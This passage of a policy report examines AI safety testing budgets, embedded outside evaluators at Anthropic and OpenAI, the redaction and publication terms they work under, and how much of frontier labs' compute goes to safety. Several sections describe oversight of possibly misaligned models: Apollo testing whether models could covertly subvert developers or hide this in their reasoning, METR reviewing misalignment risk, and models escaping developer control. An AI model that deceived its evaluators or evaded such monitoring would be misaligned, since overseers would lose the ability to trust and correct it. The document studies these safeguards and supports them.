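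On these assumptions, the $20 million in H.R. 9363 wouldn't cover even the small programme. Obernolte's $100 million would pay for the medium one and leave $40 million for the centre's other duties. If the law made companies supply the computing power, the totals would fall to $15 million, $35 million and $100 million, but the testers would then depend on equipment the companies controlled.

Hiring could take longer than finding the money. The centre would have to hire nearly four people a month, even if nobody left, to grow from about 33 staff to the medium programme's 100 within 18 months. SAFE's long delay is therefore partly realistic. Congress could shorten it by funding recruitment before the duties begin.

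### Cars, aircraft and nuclear power

Other federal safety regulators are far larger. The table uses round figures for fiscal 2024 and leaves out road safety grants to states and the cost of running air traffic control, which have no equivalent in AI testing.

| Regulator | Yearly budget | Multiple of the centre's $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $420 million | 42 |
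| Federal Aviation Administration, safety staff | $1.7 billion | 170 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | $940 million | 94 |

These agencies supervise many more companies and products than the centre does, and they enforce detailed rules that took decades to write, so the centre doesn't need 170 times its budget to watch five developers. Cost per site is a better comparison. The nuclear commission spends about $10 million a year for each of the country's 94 operating reactors, although some of that pays for its work on fuel, waste and medical materials. At that rate, overseeing five AI developers would cost about $50 million a year, close to the estimate for the medium programme.

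The commission also recovers most of its budget in fees from the companies it regulates. A similar fee would be trivial for frontier developers, because $60 million is less than one ten-thousandth of the $740 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest this year.

The three agencies' different methods roughly match the choices in the bills. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the highway agency tests samples and can order recalls. This arrangement works because the government can recall a faulty car, which it can't do with an AI model that people have already downloaded. The highway agency also crashes cars into walls and publishes the results, as the Associated Press notes, whereas the AI centre's recent findings remain private.

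Aviation shows the danger of relying on a company's own employees to check its products. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Independent verifiers would be more distant from an AI developer than its own employees are, but they would still have a reason to please the developer if it chooses and pays them.

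SAFE comes closest to the nuclear model. Since the late 1970s, the nuclear commission has stationed its own inspectors at power plants, where they can see daily operations. It limits how long each inspector stays at one plant so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. AI evaluators would have a harder task because a developer may train several new models in a year, while a reactor changes little.

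### Politics and capture

Many critics fear that a larger centre would serve the president or the industry rather than the public. This fear has some support, because in 2026 the administration removed a director partly out of dislike for his former employer. If it had the power to block models, it might also block those of companies it disliked or spare those of companies it favoured.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a matter of national security encourages secrecy, although the decisions affect everyone. Others think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more attention and money. They may be right, since the centre lacked attention from the president's advisers in June. But officials who depend on the White House for their standing will find it harder to report something it doesn't want to hear.

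The industry could also gain influence less visibly, through the centre's staff. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70 percent of people with new AI doctorates go straight into the private sector. The centre would have to recruit from the companies it tests, and many of its staff would expect to return to them. Kratsios's tours of duty would bring in current knowledge but make this problem worse. A waiting period before evaluators could join a company they had tested would help, but it would deter some applicants.

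Anthropic has offered lawmakers its own draft bill. It would let a developer pay its own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge of a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. CNA reports that Bullock found the proposal reasonable but weaker than FRONTIER. Requiring a judge's approval would be a strong safeguard against political favouritism, but a court that waits for proof of imminent harm may act too late to stop a model from escaping its developer's control.

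OpenAI's lobbyists have supported parts of FRONTIER, according to amuse on X. The account objects that a shortage of licensed verifiers could work like a ban on new competitors. The July bill partly addresses this by exempting smaller developers from continuous assessment and requiring Congress's audit office to study the market for verifiers every year. Using government evaluators would avoid dependence on private verifiers, but an understaffed agency could cause the same delays.

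Establishing the centre in law would protect it from sudden closure, and a duty to publish its findings would expose any official who ignored them. Some lawmakers also want to move it out of NIST, or out of the Commerce Department, because the department's main task is to promote economic growth. Even with these changes, the Commerce Secretary would make the final decision under SAFE, and that decision would not be independent because the president can dismiss the secretary.

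Politics would still influence these decisions if the centre weren't expanded. In June the government used its existing powers to take Anthropic's models offline, without a published standard and with little regard for its own testers. A law could require officials to apply agreed thresholds, explain their reasons and allow an appeal, so people who distrust the administration that would carry it out have the most reason to support it.

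## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

While Congress considers these bills, the outsiders who examine frontier models most closely are private organisations that the developers choose to let in. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, advocated the idea in an essay on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same kind of access. By mid-November both companies had agreements with evaluators, but on very different terms.

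### What an outside assessment needs

A tester with ordinary access can measure what a finished model does. Judging whether the company has its models under control requires much more access, because the evidence is in training records, monitoring logs, unreleased models and conversations among staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what evaluators need, starting with expertise and independence. They must know how a test can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, and they must not own shares in the company or depend on it for money. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports the other two conditions, which are access that includes training methods and safeguards, and freedom to publish.

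Evaluators also need computing power, and they usually get it from the company they are assessing. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But AI companies give it access and tokens, the units they use to charge for their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company that disliked METR's findings could stop providing either.

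Outside evaluators who know a developer's secrets are also targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it increased its spending on security.

Companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to try out embedded evaluation. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site and that the researchers' OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't disclose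 what OpenAI had removed from it.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment.

The evaluators still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after an internal review, when an assessment requires them. The six evaluators also work apart from the rest of METR, so METR researchers with other projects at Anthropic can't see their work.

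METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories they defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing the contents. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

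Anthropic gives its other outside evaluators fewer rights than METR, which is currently the only one in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing a single chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will get more information than SecureBio and won't need approval to publish.

### What METR has reported so far

METR published two assessments of Anthropic in the three weeks after the announcement, but the embedded team produced neither of them.

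*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of a report that Anthropic had written about itself in August. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that misaligned models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its eight supporting claims included that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

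METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That limit offers less protection with every new model. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker in light of examples it had left out of the public version, which outsiders couldn't see.

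METR's November assessment measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the improvement came from using AI to do the research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR studied internal test scores, computing use, staff numbers, surveys and spending on AI agents, and conducted about 15 interviews with important staff, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.)

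The central measurement used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the index's growth before and after October 2025 and found that it was 1.9 times as fast afterward (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for the index's flaws, METR estimated the true figure at around 2 but wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI use in research accounted for about 80 percent of it.

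In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because making an employee faster doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. With inside access, METR reached a higher figure because it included models the company hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that three of these models had finished training between July and October.

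Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's full report, which ran to about 100 pages, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had also withheld a few items from METR that it considered too sensitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details could help others go faster. The rules for this project let Anthropic redact anything non-public. The embedded team's rules restrict redactions more, though how much more depends on the agreed categories. Assessing research speed requires information about compute and training, which Anthropic regards as commercially sensitive.

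A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covered. If Anthropic was progressing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, it would have made about as much progress in that time as it previously made in seven months.

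METR's May review was similarly mixed. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion about automated research if the February risk report had been its only evidence. Among other things, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had since appeared. In all three reviews, METR criticised the company's argument but accepted its main conclusion. The detail of the criticism suggests real independence, though that independence will face a harder test when an evaluator has to tell a company that a valuable model is dangerous.

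### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table shows each one's task and the main limit on it, as thezvi describes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward.

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, on agreed claims |
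| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, where METR had proposed a broad survey |
| Transluce | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Serves mainly OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second, broader study of monitoring, and Transluce may return for about eight weeks in early 2027.

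Some of the promised access is generous. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data and partly trained models, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo is sending six people, as many as METR has at Anthropic. Apollo's team will test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their written reasoning would reveal it.

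OpenAI limits conversations more tightly than Anthropic does. Apollo's staff may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to meet more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

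OpenAI may redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. In its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI also reserves the right to request delays in publication. Even a delay of a few months would matter if other developers are improving their models as quickly as Anthropic.

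None of the four projects will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, reportedly over information they shared in an outside collaboration. All three see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make employees careful about what they tell an assessor.

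### The 31 December deadline

The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September calls for four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December, White House officials and the companies agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The internal team and the external auditor should be in place by 31 December, a month before the companies' 31 January 2027 deadline for setting minimum standards for their internal controls.

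The deadline applies to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop large models, didn't sign the accord, and neither did any Chinese developer. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no penalties.

The accord requires companies to find an independent auditor, but it establishes neither a common auditor nor a single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Almost any independent group could therefore qualify, even an accounting firm with no experience of frontier models. A team that spends six weeks on one question could apparently qualify too, since OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord. The White House's December statement uses the word "hiring", which is a poor fit for METR because it refuses payment, but the accord itself only requires companies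 to partner with an auditor.

### Whether there are enough evaluators, and what they would cost

Experienced evaluators are scarce, and the same few organisations do much of this work. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and in early 2026 it ran a trial assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). If all six signatories wanted a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people who understand frontier models, can keep secrets and don't own shares in the developers. Finding that many people is probably feasible over a year, but not between 3 and 31 December.

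Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs calls the arrangement a pilot and warns that a team of six would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents while trying to design its own tests. Large banks have far more resident examiners. In 2012, about 110 federal staff worked inside JPMorgan Chase.

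The main budget figure for embedded evaluation comes from Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture. In September each said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, an average of at least $200 million a year each (Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)). Nonprofits work on a much smaller scale. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded to promote AI auditing, set out to raise $13 million to support 14 staff for two years, or about $460,000 per person a year.

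A rough estimate for all six companies can start from $1 million a year per embedded evaluator. Half would cover pay, benefits and an office. A quarter would cover half the cost of a colleague outside the company who handles security, legal work and publication. The last quarter would buy computing power, so that the evaluators don't rely entirely on the company's.

| Evaluators in each company | Evaluators in all six | Cost per year |
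|---|---|---|
| 6, as METR has at Anthropic | 36 | $36 million |
| 20 | 120 | $120 million |
| 110, as at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 | 660 | $660 million |

The middle option seems the most sensible, because a frontier developer has far fewer employees than a large bank but changes its products much faster. Even the largest option would cost less than one-thousandth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest this year. If Anthropic and Accenture really spend $400 million a year between them, they could pay for 400 evaluators at this rate, though finding that many qualified people would be much harder.

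### Levels of assurance and licensed verifiers

The word "audit" can describe anything from a week of testing to permanent access, so some researchers want a scale for audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI assurance levels". The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that companies already allow. The highest would give rival countries enough confidence to rely on the audit in a treaty, even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. Anthropic's three tiers instead measure what the company lets an evaluator see and publish, which is only one factor in how much confidence an audit justifies.

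The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would both use licensed private verifiers for auditing. The idea owes much to the "regulatory markets" proposed by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under their plan, a government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and each developer must buy oversight from one of them. Competition should encourage the regulators to invent better tests. The government would measure the results and withdraw licences from regulators that were too lenient.

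The two ideas work well together, because a licence can keep out incompetent auditors and a stated level can expose a shallow audit. But both assume that auditors know how to measure the danger. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a capable model might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify. She wants evaluators to investigate open questions and publish as much evidence as possible, as scientists do. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators, and a company would find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

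Cotra's argument is persuasive for loss of control, where an official-looking certificate could easily suggest more certainty than anyone has. It is weaker for simpler matters, because an auditor can already check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, restricted access to a model or reported an accident on time. Licensing could begin with these checks while research on the harder questions continues in public. But publication requires the companies' cooperation, as the heavily redacted November assessment showed.

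### Banks, accountants and the problem of who pays

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, although it admits the parallel is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners, restrict them to agreed subjects or send them away. METR has none of these protections at Anthropic or OpenAI, and its position at OpenAI is weaker still. But METR is freer to disclose its findings than bank examiners, who must normally keep theirs confidential.

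Banking also shows that a large team isn't enough. In 2012, with those 110 examiners on site, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on the "London Whale" trades. Senate investigators found that the bank had omitted important data about the trading unit from its reports to its regulator. Evaluators at AI companies could miss a problem in much the same way if they can speak only to approved employees or can't read internal messages.

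Financial audits are closer to the accord's model because listed companies choose and pay their own auditors. Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also created a public board to inspect auditors, and no equivalent body inspects AI evaluators.

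Accenture's position is similar in some ways. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the firm, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. The fee may not matter much to Accenture, since even $200 million a year would be about 0.3 percent of its roughly $70 billion revenue. But Accenture has a business group that helps clients adopt Anthropic's models, and it could lose some of that work after a damaging report. Goodfire's independence raises a similar question, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire turned the offer down.

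METR avoids the problem of fees by relying on donors, including Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It still needs the companies' permission to enter. Donations might support a few dozen evaluators but are an unreliable way to fund a permanent system covering every frontier developer.

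An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better arrangement. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to a randomly selected group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the central fund.

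AI developers could set up a similar fund without waiting for Congress. Each of the six signatories would contribute $20 million a year, based on 20 evaluators per company, and an independent board would assign the teams and recheck some of their work. Measurements of misalignment are harder to repeat than measurements of smoke, but a second team could at least rerun the tests and reread the logs. The companies would probably object more to admitting evaluators they hadn't chosen than to the expense.

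## Safety research inside the companies: compute and containment

Outside evaluators can judge a company's safety work, but the company decides how much of it to do. It controls the chips, employs most of the people who understand its models, and runs the computers on which a dangerous new model would first appear. Its safety budget may therefore matter more than anything governments and nonprofits spend. Until 2026, outsiders knew almost nothing about how large it was.

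### Two targets from 2023

In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They repeated the call in *Science* in May 2024. The figure attracted attention because Bengio and Hinton had shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI. It is best read as a judgement that safety deserves funding on a scale comparable to capability research, since they didn't derive it from an estimate of the risk. It also includes spending on "ethical use", which covers more than preventing serious harm. No leading developer is known to have adopted it.

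In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning AI much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led a new team to do this work. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for compute, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that it had never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI published no accounts of its compute use at the time that would settle the matter.

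Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised compute would soon have been a small share of its total. The company says its computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is about 2 percent of the 2025 capacity. The promise may also have covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received, which would make it somewhat larger. A commitment set as a share of current spending, such as the third that Bengio and Hinton proposed, grows with the company.

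### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's IPO prospectus, filed in October 2026, makes it possible to express that third in dollars. The table shows the company's compute costs in billions of dollars, as given in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The last two rows are the publication's own estimates.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
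|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

A third of $5.93 billion is about $2 billion for six months. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute in the second quarter, four times as much as a year earlier. At that rate, a third of the research compute would cost about $1.2 billion a quarter.

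Anthropic's prospectus doesn't appear to say what share of its compute goes to safety. It describes the company's compute as a single pool, planned as a whole. The economist Li Gan, who used the filing to study how Anthropic divides its compute, had to take the safety figure from elsewhere. It comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September post proposing that developers regularly publish how they allocate compute. In one week of July 2026, about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute went to safety, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The share was about 12 percent for the research that AI itself was driving.

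If that week was typical, Anthropic spent roughly $360 million on safety compute in the first half of the year. The one-third target would require five or six times as much. Still, $360 million is about nine times what Britain's AI Security Institute spends in six months.

Anthropic based the estimate on a single week, which is thin evidence, and on labels that staff attached to their work as best they could. It calls the figure conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. It says "hundreds of people" there work to guard against AI's downsides. If that means 500 people, each costing $1 million a year, their pay would add $250 million in six months. But Bengio and Hinton's target applies to the whole research budget, so a fair comparison would also have to include everyone else's pay.

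Less information is available about other developers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, but it didn't separate out safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a post on a discussion site, instead examines what the companies publish. A language model sorted the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, according to the post's data page, *safety blogs*. The safety share fell markedly at Anthropic, though the post acknowledges that Anthropic may simply have started to publish more about its products. A count of titles also can't show how much a company spent on each piece of work, or what it kept private.

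### Why the accounts are hard to divide

Even a company that wanted to publish an exact safety budget would struggle to decide what to include. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, began partly as alignment research. It also made chatbots useful enough to sell, so spending on the same experiment could reasonably be classed as safety, capability or product development. Tools that reveal why a model makes mistakes are also hard to classify, because they help engineers make models better as well as safer.

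Companies can take advantage of this ambiguity. CFG's *We have no science of safe AI* warns of "safety-washing", in which a developer presents a capability improvement as progress on safety. A rule that rewarded high safety budgets would make this more tempting.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the compute that AI companies use to make models more capable. They propose counting doubtful cases toward the limit, because they would rather include some harmless work than miss real capability research. Counting everything a company does would be the most robust rule, but they reject it because it would leave no exempt compute for safety work and because they want the public to keep its access to AI models.

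Their approach makes sense for slowing development down, but it would understate safety spending because work that serves both safety and capabilities would count entirely as capability research. Reporting such work as a third category would better show how much a company contributes to safety.

### Whether other industries spend more on safety than on performance

Spending a third on safety would be a large increase for an industry that may now spend 6 percent. CFG makes that share seem modest by claiming that pharmaceuticals and nuclear power often invest more in safety than in performance. The available figures support only part of that claim.

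Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated in 2016 that companies spent an average of $1.4 billion on research for each new drug that reached the market, counting failed drugs but not the cost of capital. Of this, $965 million, or 69 percent, paid for trials in people. Drug companies therefore spend more on testing than on discovery, but the trials also have to show that the drug works. Phase I trials, which are mainly about safety, cost an average of $25 million, compared with $59 million for Phase II and $255 million for Phase III. That makes Phase I about 7 percent of the cost of taking one drug through all three phases. The later trials also reveal side effects, but they usually focus on whether patients get better. Of the drug failures in those phases between 2013 and 2015, 52 percent were due to lack of effect and 24 percent to safety.

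Nuclear power is harder to judge because safety is built into the plant. US reactors produce about 775 million megawatt-hours a year at a cost of around $31 each, or $24 billion in total. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget is about 4 percent of that. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, American operators spent about $4 billion on backup pumps, generators and other protection, equal to two months of generating costs. The full cost of safety is certainly higher, because it also includes thick containment buildings, spare cooling systems, guards and operator training. No standard set of accounts separates these from the cost of producing electricity.

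Public nuclear research is the best support for CFG's claim. The EU's research programme for 2021 to 2025 had €1.38 billion, of which €583 million was for fusion. Most of the remaining €800 million was for safety, radiation protection, waste and security. But the US Energy Department's nuclear office had about $1.7 billion in 2024, mainly for new reactors and fuels. Some of those designs are meant to be safer, which again makes the spending hard to classify.

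The claim is roughly right about testing in medicine and about European research on nuclear fission, but unproven for either industry's whole budget. Neither industry sets its spending by a fixed percentage. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until it has convinced a regulator, so it pays for whatever evidence that takes. AI has no equivalent standard of proof, and a target such as one-third is a crude substitute for one.

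### Gan's model of who gives up compute

A target also doesn't specify where the extra compute should come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models that choice for a single AI company. In the model, a regulator divides the company's chips among capability research, safety research and customers to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, defined as permanent loss of human control over AI.

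The model covers the same "takeoff period" as Gan's study of three racing companies, with the same 18 months at full speed and the same shares of 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety. Customers get the other 45 percent. The company's total compute doubles every six months. The danger at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × g] × e^(−S)

Here F is the capability of the company's best model, and g is how fast F is rising. h(F) is the danger of having such a model in use for a month, and k(F) is the danger from each further step in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves all later danger, so early discoveries are worth more than late ones.

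Additional compute brings diminishing returns in safety knowledge. Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning would continue without dedicated compute, for instance because the company learns from models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent would therefore speed up learning by only about a fifth.

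If the compute for safety research comes from serving customers, capability research stays on schedule but customers get poorer service. If it comes from capability research, safety researchers have more time before each dangerous step, but the company spends longer exposed to the danger at each level. Customers also get better models later, and they may have to wait for the chips that capability research would free up when it finished.

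Compute for extra safety work can come from customer services or from capability research. Which choice loses customers less service for each unit of danger removed depends on how much compute they could use once the takeoff period ended. If they could use at least 63.5 percent of all compute, delaying that point would lose them a lot of service, so the compute for safety should come from customer services. Below that threshold, customers lose less if it comes from capability research.

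The table shows results for a starting probability of catastrophe of 75 percent. In every row, the added compute for safety comes from the share that serves customers, and capability research keeps its 50 percent. The last row applies Gan's equations to Bengio and Hinton's target, which is not one of Gan's policies. That target requires safety to have 25 percent of all compute when capability research has 50 percent.

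| Policy | Safety's share of compute | Services customers lose | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | none | 75% |
| Constant share | 15% | 11.5% | 58% |
| Most safety work early | over 33%, falling to 5% | 11.5% | 51% |
| One-third of research compute | 25% | 25% | about 46% |

The losses are a share of what customers would have received during the takeoff period. If the starting probability is 25 percent, doing most of the safety work early lowers it to 14 percent, and the one-third rule lowers it to about 12 percent. Doing the safety work earlier removes another 7 percentage points without taking anything more from customers, because compute is scarcer at the start and early knowledge reduces nearly all the danger still to come.

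Slowing capability research also becomes worthwhile when customers sacrifice much more. If they gave up 69 percent of their services and all the released chips could be used, the best policy that Gan tested would lower the probability to 21 percent, compared with 30 percent without any cut to capability research.

All of these percentages follow from assumptions about quantities that nobody has measured. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent, and the judgement that a stricter safety regime would lower the probability to 40 percent. Gan interprets that regime as a 12-month pause and uses the 40 percent figure to set how productive safety research is. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. If the danger continued at full strength, a constant safety share of about 15 percent would leave the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent.

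The advice about where the extra safety compute should come from is just as sensitive. Gan finds that it should always come from capability research if that research uses more than 64 percent of a company's compute. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that the company should slow its capability research. But that figure includes compute for free users. Excluding them lowers it to about 66 percent, and also excluding safety research lowers it to about 62 percent. Anthropic is too close to the 64 percent threshold for the model's recommendation to be reliable.

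The model is more useful for showing that somebody has to pay for safety compute. It also suggests that waiting is harmful, and this result depends less on the exact numbers, as long as safety knowledge stays useful when AI models improve.

### Minimum shares of compute

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that regulators set minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. The proposal would also limit which models companies may use for research and cap the risk they may take each month. Capability research could use only the compute left after the two minimums, so the rule would slow development as well as support safety research.

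The minimum for customers is important because, under a rule that covered only safety, a company could take all the extra compute from its customers and keep racing. In Gan's study of rival companies, extra safety work without a limit on speed helped far less than slowing down. Applying the rule to every developer would also keep a cautious company from falling behind.

President Trump's September accord with AI companies does not set a share of compute for safety, and enforcing one would require new record-keeping. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how enforcement could work. Romeo Dean also helped write the AI Futures Project's proposal.

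A company would log each job that runs on its chips, recording who started it, which chips it used, for how long, and what code and data it involved. Software and staff would classify the jobs. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals with an estimate of the error, and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as unrelated to capability. An outside auditor would check the results. Ideally, false statements would carry legal penalties, as they do in financial reports.

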